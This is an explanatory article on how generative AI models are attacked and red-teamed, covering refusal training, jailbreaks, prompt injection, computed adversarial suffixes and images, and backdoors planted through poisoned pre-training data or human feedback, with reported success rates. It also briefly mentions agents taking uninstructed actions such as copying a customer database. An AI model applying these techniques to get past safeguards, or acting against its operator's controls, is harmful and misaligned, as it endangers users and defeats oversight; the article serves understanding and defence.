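# How generative AI models are steered into harmful output, and how red teams assess the risk

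## Generative models, their safeguards and their attackers

A generative model is an artificial-intelligence (AI) model that produces text, images, audio or computer code, whereas a predictive model assigns a label or a number, as a spam filter does with an email. People use generative models as chatbots, search tools and programming assistants. Most requests are harmless, but some are for help with a weapon, a fraud or a cyberattack, and a model with broad enough knowledge may be able to give it. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are any measures against harmful use, such as training the model to decline harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, checking accounts and monitoring use.

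People still get past these safeguards. No current generative AI system is immune to misuse, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines technology and federal programmes for Congress. In one recent case, researchers claimed to have circumvented a new system's safeguards one day after its release.

Adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, is older than chatbots. Researchers were corrupting the training data of worm detectors in 2006 and of spam filters in 2008. Much of the field's common vocabulary comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards. Its *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy of attacks on predictive and generative models. Generative models have some weaknesses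 already known in classifiers, and others that exist only because they follow written instructions and give open-ended answers.

### How a text model comes to refuse

A text model handles language as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the developer runs an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, through the model and adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters should be trained on 11 trillion tokens, which is more text than anyone could read, let alone vet. To predict the next token in a chemistry textbook, a model has to learn some chemistry, and the same applies to program code and descriptions of how frauds work. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues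 whatever text it receives and has some capabilities that its developer doesn't want along with those the developer does.

Later stages turn the base model into an assistant. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate them with InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model on a small, high-quality set of ideal responses. The task is still to predict the next token.
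2. People compare alternative responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer.
3. In reinforcement learning, the assistant generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the assistant's parameters towards responses with higher scores.

Steps 2 and 3 together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each step can teach the model to refuse. The ideal responses include some that decline a harmful request, the human raters prefer a refusal to a helpful answer when the request is dangerous, and the reward model then gives refusals a high score in similar cases. Refusal training is any training after the main run that teaches a model to decline harmful requests.

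These stages change when the model uses a capability, but they do not reliably remove it from the parameters. The best evidence is that attackers can undo the training. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that aim to "recover or re-enable potentially harmful capabilities", including further fine-tuning that removes refusals. If refusal training had erased the knowledge, attackers would have nothing to recover. A refusal is better understood as a learned response to certain kinds of request, and a dangerous request in an unfamiliar form may not trigger it.

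### One request, from prompt to output

Suppose a bank runs a chatbot on another company's model, and a user asks the chatbot to write an email that would trick people into giving up their passwords.

Before any model processes the request, the provider can check the user's account. It may require proof of identity for some services or refuse a user with a record of abuse.

The bank's software then assembles the model's input. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the deploying organisation's instructions, such as a description of the chatbot's job and the topics it should avoid. It then adds the earlier turns of the conversation, any documents it has fetched from a database or the web (a technique called retrieval-augmented generation), and the user's request, joining everything into one sequence. Vassilev and colleagues explain that many of the security problems in such applications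 arise because data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. They compare the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant only for data. The system prompt offers some protection, but only training makes the model give it more weight than the text that follows.

A safety classifier, a separate model that blocks inputs or outputs it judges harmful, may examine the request next. If the request passes, the main model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it, including the answer so far. Refusal training takes effect at this stage. Given the request for a fraudulent email, a well-trained model assigns a much higher probability to the opening words of a refusal than to those of the email. If the model writes the email anyway, a classifier on the output side can still block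 it.

The application determines what happens to the output. A chatbot displays it. Other software inserts it into a web page or runs it as a command with no person watching. An agent uses a model and tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task in many steps. It feeds the result of each step back into the model's input, so hostile text can enter at each step. The last stage is monitoring, in which the provider keeps records, looks for patterns such as one account sending dozens of variants of a refused request, and can close the account.

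Few deployments have all of these layers. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, comes with only its refusal training, and whoever runs it decides whether to add the other layers. Safeguards also need continuous work and significant resources, and GAO notes that developers' incentives mostly favour performance over security.

### System override and harmful output

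"System override" has no settled definition in the field, but a workable one is getting a model to act against the instructions or limits that its developer or deployer has set. Harmful output is a separate idea, meaning content that injures someone or helps someone to do so. GAO's examples are advice on building weapons, help with crimes such as cyberattacks, help with self-harm, and deepfakes (convincing fabricated images or recordings).

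Overriding a model's instructions and producing harmful output can each happen without the other. A user who gets a bank's chatbot to write a school essay has overridden the system prompt, but the essay is harmless. A model whose developer never set limits on fraudulent emails will write one on request, which is harmful output without an override.

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should prevent. Even a blunt request counts if it works. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks, which makes it far more useful to an attacker than one that works once. In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, so the user may be the victim. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection because they also use "prompt injection"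 for instructions in a user's own input.

Ordinary errors, such as an invented court case or a wrong dose for a medicine, may do real damage, but nobody has made the model act against its limits, and the NIST taxonomy leaves out this kind of inaccuracy. GAO mentions a harder case, in which a system fails to discourage a user's interest in self-harm. The content is harmful even though there is no attacker. The output alone does not always show which kind of failure occurred, so assessors also need the input and the limits in force at the time.

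Models can also do harm unprompted, which has become a practical concern with agents. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published practices for handling incidents in the training and evaluation of agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's controls. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term a September 2026 order requires the federal government to use for AI. Hindustan Times reproduces the order in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.) An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. Actions caused by a prompt injection therefore count as instructed, as do those caused by a deliberate backdoor, a hidden behaviour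 that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

The presence of an attacker also distinguishes override from unprompted harm. An agent that copies a customer database because of a planted instruction has been overridden. If it copies the database because that is the quickest way to complete a legitimate task, no attacker is involved, and a defence against hostile instructions would not have helped.

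### The dual-use foundation model

A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other organisations build many different applications on. It is dual-use when it is capable enough to help with seriously harmful tasks as well as useful ones. The best-known official definition comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, and it has five conditions (Federal Register, 2023). The model must be trained on broad data, generally use self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels, as in next-token prediction), contain "at least tens of billions of parameters", apply across a wide range of contexts, and perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it does, at tasks that seriously threaten security, economic security, or public health or safety.

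The order gave three examples of such tasks:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The definition also covers models that reach users with technical safeguards against these uses. It therefore depends on what a model could do without its refusals, which fits what happens in training. The words "easily modified" extend it to an open-weight model that refuses when released but that someone else could retrain the next day. The parameter count is the weakest of the conditions, since size is only a rough guide to what a model can do. NTIA, the telecommunications agency in the US Commerce Department, pointed out that AI researchers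 often use "foundation model" without any such threshold, and that not every foundation model has dual-use capabilities.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, 2025), but the term *dual-use foundation model* has survived in technical documents. NIST's online glossary still included the full 2023 definition in May 2026. The term also appears in the title of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST, 2025), a second public draft released five days before the revocation. NIST took comments on the draft until 15 March 2025, and no final version seems to have followed.

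The older term has a public meaning but no longer has legal force. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, uses "covered frontier model" instead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order does not define this term and leaves the choice of models to a classified benchmarking process based on cyber capabilities. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed the choice of models among the things outsiders could not determine.

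### What attackers want, and what they can reach

The NIST taxonomy groups attacks by the attacker's goal. Three goals are familiar from computer security and apply to both predictive and generative systems. An attack on *availability* stops other people from getting timely service, for instance by making the system do needless computation. An attack on *integrity* makes the system produce what the attacker wants, such as an image classifier labeling a stop sign as a speed limit or a research assistant giving a slanted summary of a company's accounts. An attack on *privacy* extracts information the attacker shouldn't have access to, such as training data, the model's parameters or documents in a connected database.

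For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add *misuse enablement*, in which the attacker deliberately circumvents technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. Attacks on availability, integrity and privacy mostly hurt the owner or other users. In misuse enablement, the attacker may be a paying customer for whom the system works well, and the people in danger may not know the system exists. Predictive AI offers little scope for this kind of attack, because a classifier that sorts X-rays has no broader knowledge for its owner to restrict. The taxonomy can cover misuse enablement without listing harms, because the techniques are often the same whatever the attacker wants to misuse the model for.

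Goals say little about who can carry out an attack. For that, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access:

- **Training data.** The attacker inserts or alters some of what the model learns from. Tampering of this kind, with the aim of changing how the trained model behaves, is poisoning. Some public datasets are just lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy a few of the domains and replace what is on them.
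- **Queries.** The attacker sends inputs and sees outputs, as any customer can. Some services reveal more than others, such as the probability of each token, or let the user adjust how the model chooses its words.
- **Resources.** The attacker edits a web page or document that the model will later read, and may never touch the system itself.
- **The model.** The attacker changes the parameters, either in a downloaded copy or through a fine-tuning service that the provider sells.

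Much of what attackers can do depends on how the developer releases the model. Publishing the parameters lets anyone inspect and change them. A hosted service can limit outsiders to queries if it doesn't offer fine-tuning. Responsibility is also divided, since one company may train the foundation model, another adapt it and a third connect it to customer records. A flaw in the foundation model can affect every application built on it, and each application may give attackers new ways in.

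Attackers differ in their knowledge of a system as well as their access to it. A white-box attacker knows the system fully, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what queries reveal. Grey-box attackers fall in between. An attacker who has the parameters can use them to compute an adversarial example, which is an input designed to make a model fail. Lack of knowledge is less of an obstacle because attacks can transfer, meaning that an attack found on one model may also work on another. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the particular defence it faces, and a defence has not been seriously tested if it has faced only attackers who do not know about it.

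Testing is unusually important in this field. Parts of modern cryptography rest on formal proofs of security under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues note that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and that most defences are supported only by their apparent success in practice. So developers use red teams, which are people or programs that have permission to attack a system in order to find its failures. Order 14110 described AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". A red team often reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge is the person or model that decides whether an output is harmful. Risk also depends on uplift, which is how much more the model helps an attacker than the tools already available.

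The table below lists the main classes of vulnerability. The labels in the third column come from comparing NIST's taxonomy for predictive AI with its taxonomy for generative AI. NIST does not sort the classes this way, and the label "altered" in particular is a matter of judgement.

| Vulnerability class | Access the attacker needs | Relation to predictive AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Queries; knowledge of the parameters helps | Shared | Small computed changes to an input can mislead either kind of model |
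| Poisoned training data | Training data | Shared | Both kinds learn from data that outsiders may influence |
| Tampered models from a supplier | The model | Shared | Both kinds pass between organisations as finished files |
| Model extraction | Queries | Shared | Outputs give away information about the model behind them |
| Inputs that force excess computation | Queries | Shared | Either kind can waste time and energy on a costly input |
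| Backdoors | Training data or the model, plus a way to supply the trigger | Altered | In a classifier the trigger forces a wrong label; in a generative model it can act as a universal jailbreak |
| Leaks of training data | Queries | Altered | A generative model can reproduce passages of its training data in its output |
| Jailbreaks | Queries | Specific to generative AI | The model has capabilities that its safeguards hold back |
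| Extraction of the system prompt | Queries | Specific to generative AI | The deployer's instructions are part of the text that the model can repeat |
| Prompt injection | Resources | Specific to generative AI | Instructions and data arrive in the same channel |
| Removal of refusal training | The model | Specific to generative AI | Further training can undo refusals and leave the capabilities in place |

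## Inputs computed to make a model fail: a weakness shared with classifiers

Researchers had demonstrated adversarial examples in spam filters by 2004, according to Vassilev and colleagues. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found them in deep neural networks, which today's chatbots also use. They took photographs that AlexNet, an image classifier, labelled correctly, and computed the smallest change to each one that would produce a different label of their choice. AlexNet labelled the altered photographs "ostrich". On a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1, the average change was about 0.0065, which a person can hardly see.

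Random noise doesn't have this effect. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to pictures of handwritten digits until they were almost unreadable, and a classifier still got about half of them right. Changes about a sixteenth as large, but computed to make that classifier fail, reduced its accuracy to zero.

### How small changes add up

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its loss, a number that is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the input to raise the loss. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that worked. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, instead fixed a limit, ε, on the change to any single input value. If x is the input, y its correct label, δ the change and L the loss, the attacker's problem is:

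maximise L(x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every input value i

For photographs they set ε to about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store.

A linear classifier shows why such a small limit can be enough. It computes a score by multiplying each input value by a weight and adding up the results. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every value with a negative one. Every change raises the score, and the total increase is ε × m × n, where n is the number of weights and m is their average size. With 1,000 weights of average size 0.01 and an ε of 0.1, the score rises by 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 1, although each change adds only 0.001 on average. This moves a picture that scored 0.8 on the safe side of the boundary to the wrong side.

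With 10,000 weights of the same size, the score would shift by 10, so an attacker can move the score further when the input has more values. Random changes mostly cancel out. If every weight in the original example is exactly 0.01 in size and the attacker picks each direction by coin toss, the score typically moves by only about 0.03.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, though nonlinear, behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply, because designers build them from parts that are easy to train. The gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each input value, takes the place of the weights. Altering each image using a single gradient calculation made a digit classifier misclassify 89.4% of the altered images at ε = 0.25, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

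One defence, adversarial training, is to add such images to the training set with their correct labels and keep computing new ones as the model changes. This cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training on random noise of the same size left it at 86% or more. The model's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

In this experiment the defended network also did slightly better on ordinary digits, but this is unusual. Vassilev and colleagues describe an inherent trade-off between robustness and accuracy, and list lower accuracy as a limitation of adversarial training. The method also requires more computation, because the developer has to generate attacks throughout training, and it prepares the model best for the kind of change the developer anticipated.

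Attackers don't always need the model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods can fool a classifier through queries alone, typically fewer than 1,000. Researchers have also used physical objects, misleading face recognition with printed eyeglass frames and a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers.

Criminals may find simpler methods good enough. In one study that Vassilev and colleagues cite, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing the changes.

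### Why one input can fool several models

Another way to attack a model without its parameters is to compute the input on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. Szegedy and colleagues measured this transfer between small digit classifiers. A network with 100 units per layer misclassified 20.3% of the images computed for a network with 200, but made no errors on digits with a larger amount of random noise. In the opposite direction, the error rate was 6.6%. Transfer also occurred between networks trained on separate data.

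A single change can also work on many inputs. Vassilev and colleagues describe "universal" perturbations, each of which causes errors when added to most images and also works on networks of different designs.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute transfer to models learning similar weights when they are trained on the same task. A change that lines up with one model's weights therefore tends to line up with another's. In their test, when a simple linear classifier and a deep network both misclassified an altered digit, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

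In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) asked what the models have in common. Training rewards any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not a person would notice it. They call a pattern, or feature, useful if it correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if the correlation survives the worst change the attacker is allowed to make, and non-robust if it doesn't. They claim that ordinary datasets contain many useful but non-robust features, and that adversarial examples work by reversing them.

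They tested the claim on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes:

1. They chose a class at random for each training photograph and changed the photograph just enough for an existing classifier to assign it to that class.
2. They relabelled the photograph to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "ship".
3. They trained a new classifier on these photographs alone and tested it on ordinary ones with their true labels.

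The new classifier got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The training set looked mislabelled to a person, so the classifier must have learned almost entirely from the fragile features.

Traces of the robust features may have leaked into the altered photographs. Ilyas and colleagues therefore ran a second version, in which they chose the new label according to the original class, so that anything visible pointed consistently to the wrong answer. The new classifier still got 43.7% right.

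If fragile features are real properties of the data, separately trained models will learn many of the same ones, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. This would also help to explain why adversarial training reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, since a model that has to ignore these features loses useful information. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that every adversarial example arises this way, and they mention another researcher who constructed some that do not. Their experiments used image classifiers, so their account applies to chatbots only by analogy.

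### What changes for a text generator

Unlike a classifier, a text generator has no label to change. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) described the best-known computed attack on a text generator in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They left the harmful request unchanged and added a suffix, a short string of tokens computed to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing to the request.

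The opening of the answer is a practical target because the attacker doesn't know in advance which of many possible harmful answers the model would give. It is also effective because each token depends on the answer so far, and a model that has begun to comply tends to continue.

The probability of the whole opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that product. If a model gives each of five opening tokens a probability of 0.1, the opening has a probability of 0.00001, and if it gives each token 0.9, the opening has a probability of 0.59. Moderate shifts at each token can therefore turn a near-certain refusal into a likely agreement.

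Text is harder to optimise than images. An attacker can make a pixel very slightly brighter, but can only change a token by replacing it with another. Because the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, the attacker can use it only to pick out promising replacements, and then has to test them. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has about 10⁹⁰ possible forms, far too many to test them all. Because of these difficulties, automated attacks on chatbots mostly failed before 2023.

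On the other hand, a jailbreak input doesn't have to look normal, because the attacker is the one typing it. The suffix can be gibberish, whereas an altered road sign still has to look like a road sign to passers-by.

A simple defence against the gibberish is to block inputs that a language model calculates to be far less probable than normal writing. Such a filter has to tolerate program code, rare languages and bad typing, which can also look improbable. It does not stop jailbreaks written in ordinary language, and an adaptive attacker can search for a suffix that reads more naturally.

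Success is also harder to establish for a chatbot than for a classifier. When a classifier labels a photograph of a bus "ostrich", anyone can see that the label is wrong. A chatbot may start by agreeing to a request and then provide nothing useful, so someone has to judge whether the attack worked. Zou and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it made a reasonable attempt at the harmful task, and acknowledged that this might require human judgement.

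### The results of 2023

Zou and colleagues first computed suffixes on open-weight models, whose gradients they could calculate. They optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests at once, then tried it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of the new requests with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, both small open chat models. In NIST's taxonomy, this is a white-box attack and the suffix is a universal jailbreak.

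They then tested suffixes computed on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open model, against commercial systems they could only query. The table gives the share of 388 harmful requests on which each attempt succeeded.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request with one computed suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
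| Success with at least one of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row overstates the attack if read as the strength of a single input, but it is a fair measure of what a persistent user could do with four inputs. PaLM 2's figures also come from a looser test, which counted an attempt as a success if any of eight sampled answers succeeded.

Even so, the attack had worked on companies' products without any access to their parameters. It succeeded most often on GPT-3.5, and Zou and colleagues suggest this is because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. That fits the idea that attacks transfer best between models that have learned similar things. But even in 2023, the attack almost always failed on Claude 2.

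Later work examined models' internal computations to find out why some suffixes transfer. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, computed 10,000 suffixes for each of four small open models. They used the refusal direction, which is a model's average activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) on harmful requests minus its average activations on harmless ones. Adding this direction to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it suppresses refusals of harmful ones.

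Suffixes that moved the activations strongly away from the refusal direction were more likely to work on new requests. They worked most easily on requests that barely activated that direction without a suffix. How close a new request was in meaning to the original only weakly predicted whether the suffix would work. Some suffixes failed on the request they were computed for but succeeded on others, so a red team that tests a suffix only on its original request can underestimate how effective it is.

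*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) describes a related mechanism in which the more universal a suffix is, the more it dominates the model's processing of the last few tokens before the answer begins. Weakening that influence at least halved the attack's success, with little loss of usefulness on other tasks.

### Transfer to newer models

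Within a year, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) repeated the computation on the same groups of source models and found that the suffixes transferred inconsistently. They transferred particularly poorly to Llama 2, Gemma and Starling, three families of open models that had received safety training based on preferences between answers.

The commercial models show a similar decline. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that Zou and colleagues' attack succeeded in 98.3% of attempts on GPT-3.5, 12.7% on GPT-4o and 1.3% on Claude Sonnet 4. Improved versions of the attack also do worse on newer models. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports a success rate of 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo but acknowledges that its rates "remain low" on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. A high rate on GPT-3.5 is now very weak evidence that an attack works on other models, yet *SALSA*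 (November 2026) still used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o as its commercial targets.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested computed suffixes for another purpose, making agents follow planted instructions. It used only cases in which the suffix had already worked on Qwen3-4B, the model it was computed on. In those cases, the suffixes worked about 25–36% of the time on other Qwen models. Outside the Qwen family the attack mostly failed, with a best success rate of 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

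However, *SlotGCG* (2026) and *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) both claim that attacks made with newer methods transfer effectively to commercial GPT and Gemini models. Measurements of attack success are also noisy. According to *Sockpuppetting* (2026), published success rates for Zou and colleagues' attack on Llama-2-7B range from 23.7% to 88%.

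A model that stops a standard attack can still be vulnerable to a stronger one. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025), a defended Llama model stopped the standard attack every time, but a stronger version got through on 75.3% of first attempts.

A suffix computed on a small open model now seems to work poorly against a commercial model from another family. The tests don't show how much of the improved resistance comes from training, from filters or from the growing difference between the small source models and their targets, and most of the commercial models tested are more than a year old. If the target is an open-weight model, however, the attacker can compute the suffix directly on the target. A developer's red team can do the same with an unreleased model, and can test for weaknesses that outsiders would struggle to find.

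### Images and sound as inputs

Many chatbots now accept pictures and speech as well as text. A multimodal model, which handles more than one kind of input, converts a picture into internal numbers and processes them together with the user's words. Attackers can therefore alter the picture, as they did with image classifiers, which is easier than altering text. They can use the gradient directly to change pixel values by tiny amounts, and the altered picture can still look normal. Sound can be altered in the same way. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that takes an existing recording and produces a very similar one that a speech recognition system transcribes as any text the attacker chooses.

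Computed images also transfer to current commercial models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) used 1,000 pairs of pictures, each with a source picture to alter and a target picture whose content the model should report instead. The average success rate across three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash was 66.7%, compared with about 45% for the best earlier method. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the new method raised the rate from 25.0% to 55.7%.

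*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes examples of successful attacks on GPT, Gemini and Claude models through their ordinary browser interfaces. The models described an altered picture of a panda as a dog, and an altered picture of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings.

These rates are much higher than those for text suffixes, but they count classification errors, such as mistaking a panda for a dog, rather than harmful instructions. These errors can still matter, for example if an agent acts on what it finds in a picture, or if a company uses the model to screen images for banned content.

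The evidence on harmful text comes from older models. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports average success rates of 17% to 35% for computed images on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The 66.7% figure is not an estimate of the chance of jailbreaking a current model with a picture.

Newer models seem to resist some of these attacks better. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tested small commercial models by asking whether altered pictures and captions matched, and found the GPT-5 versions more robust than the GPT-4.1 ones. But developers still have no practical general defence. Adversarial training has the same drawbacks as it did for classifiers, and Zou and colleagues observed in 2023 that developers of vision systems almost never used the leading defences, because they were slow, reduced accuracy and covered only narrowly defined attacks. A filter for improbable text can't help when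 the request that accompanies the picture is ordinary prose.

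## Poisoned training data and tampered models: a second shared weakness

Unlike an adversarial example, which changes the input to a finished model, poisoning changes the data a model learns from. The developer's own training then builds the effect into the model. Vassilev and colleagues use the same identifying codes for data poisoning, backdoors and tampered models from a supplier in both the predictive and generative halves of their taxonomy.

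Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and some makes it fail on one chosen input. A backdoor makes the model fail only when the input contains a trigger, so it is harder to notice. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), the first hidden "Trojan" in a neural network dates from 2013.

### A backdoor in a classifier

Suppose a company trains a road-sign classifier on 100,000 photographs from the web, and an attacker controls 500 of them.

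1. The attacker adds a small yellow square to 500 pictures of stop signs and labels them "speed limit".
2. The company trains the classifier. On the other stop signs, shape and colour predict the label. On the altered ones they predict the wrong label, and only the square accounts for the right one, so training gives the square enough weight to outvote everything else.
3. Once the classifier is in use, the attacker puts a yellow square on a real stop sign.

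In the terms Ilyas and colleagues used for adversarial examples, the attacker has made the square a useful feature. The attacker does not need the model's parameters or any calculation at the time of the attack.

The company tests the classifier on photographs without yellow squares, and its accuracy looks normal. Testing it on ten times as many such photographs would give the same result, because the attack doesn't affect accuracy on ordinary inputs.

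### What changes for a text generator

A poisoned example for a text generator is a document or conversation, and the trigger is followed by text. The hidden behaviour can therefore be anything the model can write, such as gibberish, praise for a product, an answer to a request it would normally refuse or, in an agent, a command.

Guessing the trigger is also impractical. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10¹³ possible three-token triggers.

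Generative models also have several training stages, each with its own data and its own people. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an attacker who works as one of the human raters:

1. The rater writes a harmful request and adds a secret trigger word.
2. The rater sees two answers and marks the more harmful one as better.
3. The reward model learns to prefer harmful answers when the trigger is present and safe answers when it isn't.
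4. Reinforcement learning then passes this preference on to the chatbot.

Developers use human feedback because a model can generalise from a limited number of ratings to requests that no rater saw. The backdoor generalises in the same way, so anyone who knows the trigger word can add it to any harmful request. This makes the word a universal jailbreak that needs no searching or clever wording.

Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack by altering a public set of ratings and training versions of Llama 2 on it. Poisoning 0.5% of the set, or 212 conversations, reduced the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer from 75% to 44%, which is below chance, when the trigger was present. On ordinary test conversations, its accuracy held up even with 10% of the data poisoned.

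The chatbot itself was harder to corrupt, because in the last stage of training the attacker can neither write the answers nor rate them. The backdoor survived reliably only when about 5% of the ratings, or about 2,100 conversations, were poisoned. The attack also depends on the developer reusing the raters' requests in reinforcement learning. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the request and another rate the answers, so that a single dishonest rater controls less of the process.

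### Getting poison into web data

An attacker outside the developer's company can poison pre-training data by putting text where the developer's software will collect it. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public dataset of pictures and captions, would cost about $60.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at a cheaper route, the comment sections of other people's websites. They estimated how much of this text reaches a training set by simulating each step on real web pages, without posting anything:

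- 3.4% of the pages had comments;
- 71.9% of comments planted on those pages survived the conversion to plain text;
- 5.5% of the pages that were left passed the filters for language and quality.

Multiplying the three gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to post on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set. Graf and colleagues estimate a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and consider this feasible with automated posting.

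Poisoned text in web advertisements never reached the training set, because the software that collects pages doesn't pick it up. Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and other unnatural poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

### Whether larger models need more poison

Until 2025, researchers mostly assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data to poison a model. That would protect large models, since a percentage of a huge dataset is a lot of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

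They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then a string of random tokens. The attack was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

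With 250 documents, the attack succeeded at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. With 100 documents, it failed at every size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, and the poisoned share of the data was:

- **600 million parameters:** 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035%, or one token in about 29,000;
- **13 billion parameters:** 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016%, or one token in about 620,000.

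The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it from the poisoning. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned documents. Another possible reason is that clean documents hardly ever contain the trigger, so they do little to correct what the model has learned about it.

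Gibberish is convenient to test because it shows up during pre-training, but it isn't very harmful. The study also planted a switch from English to German in pre-training, which is harmless too. Souly and colleagues tested compliance with harmful requests only in fine-tuning. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

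Anthropic acknowledges in its account of the study that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours, which earlier work had found harder to plant. The constant number is also not firmly established as a general rule. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and how far training has progressed.

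Anthropic also argues that the finding helps attackers less than it seems to, because attackers' main difficulty is getting any text into the training set. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could simply make that page longer.

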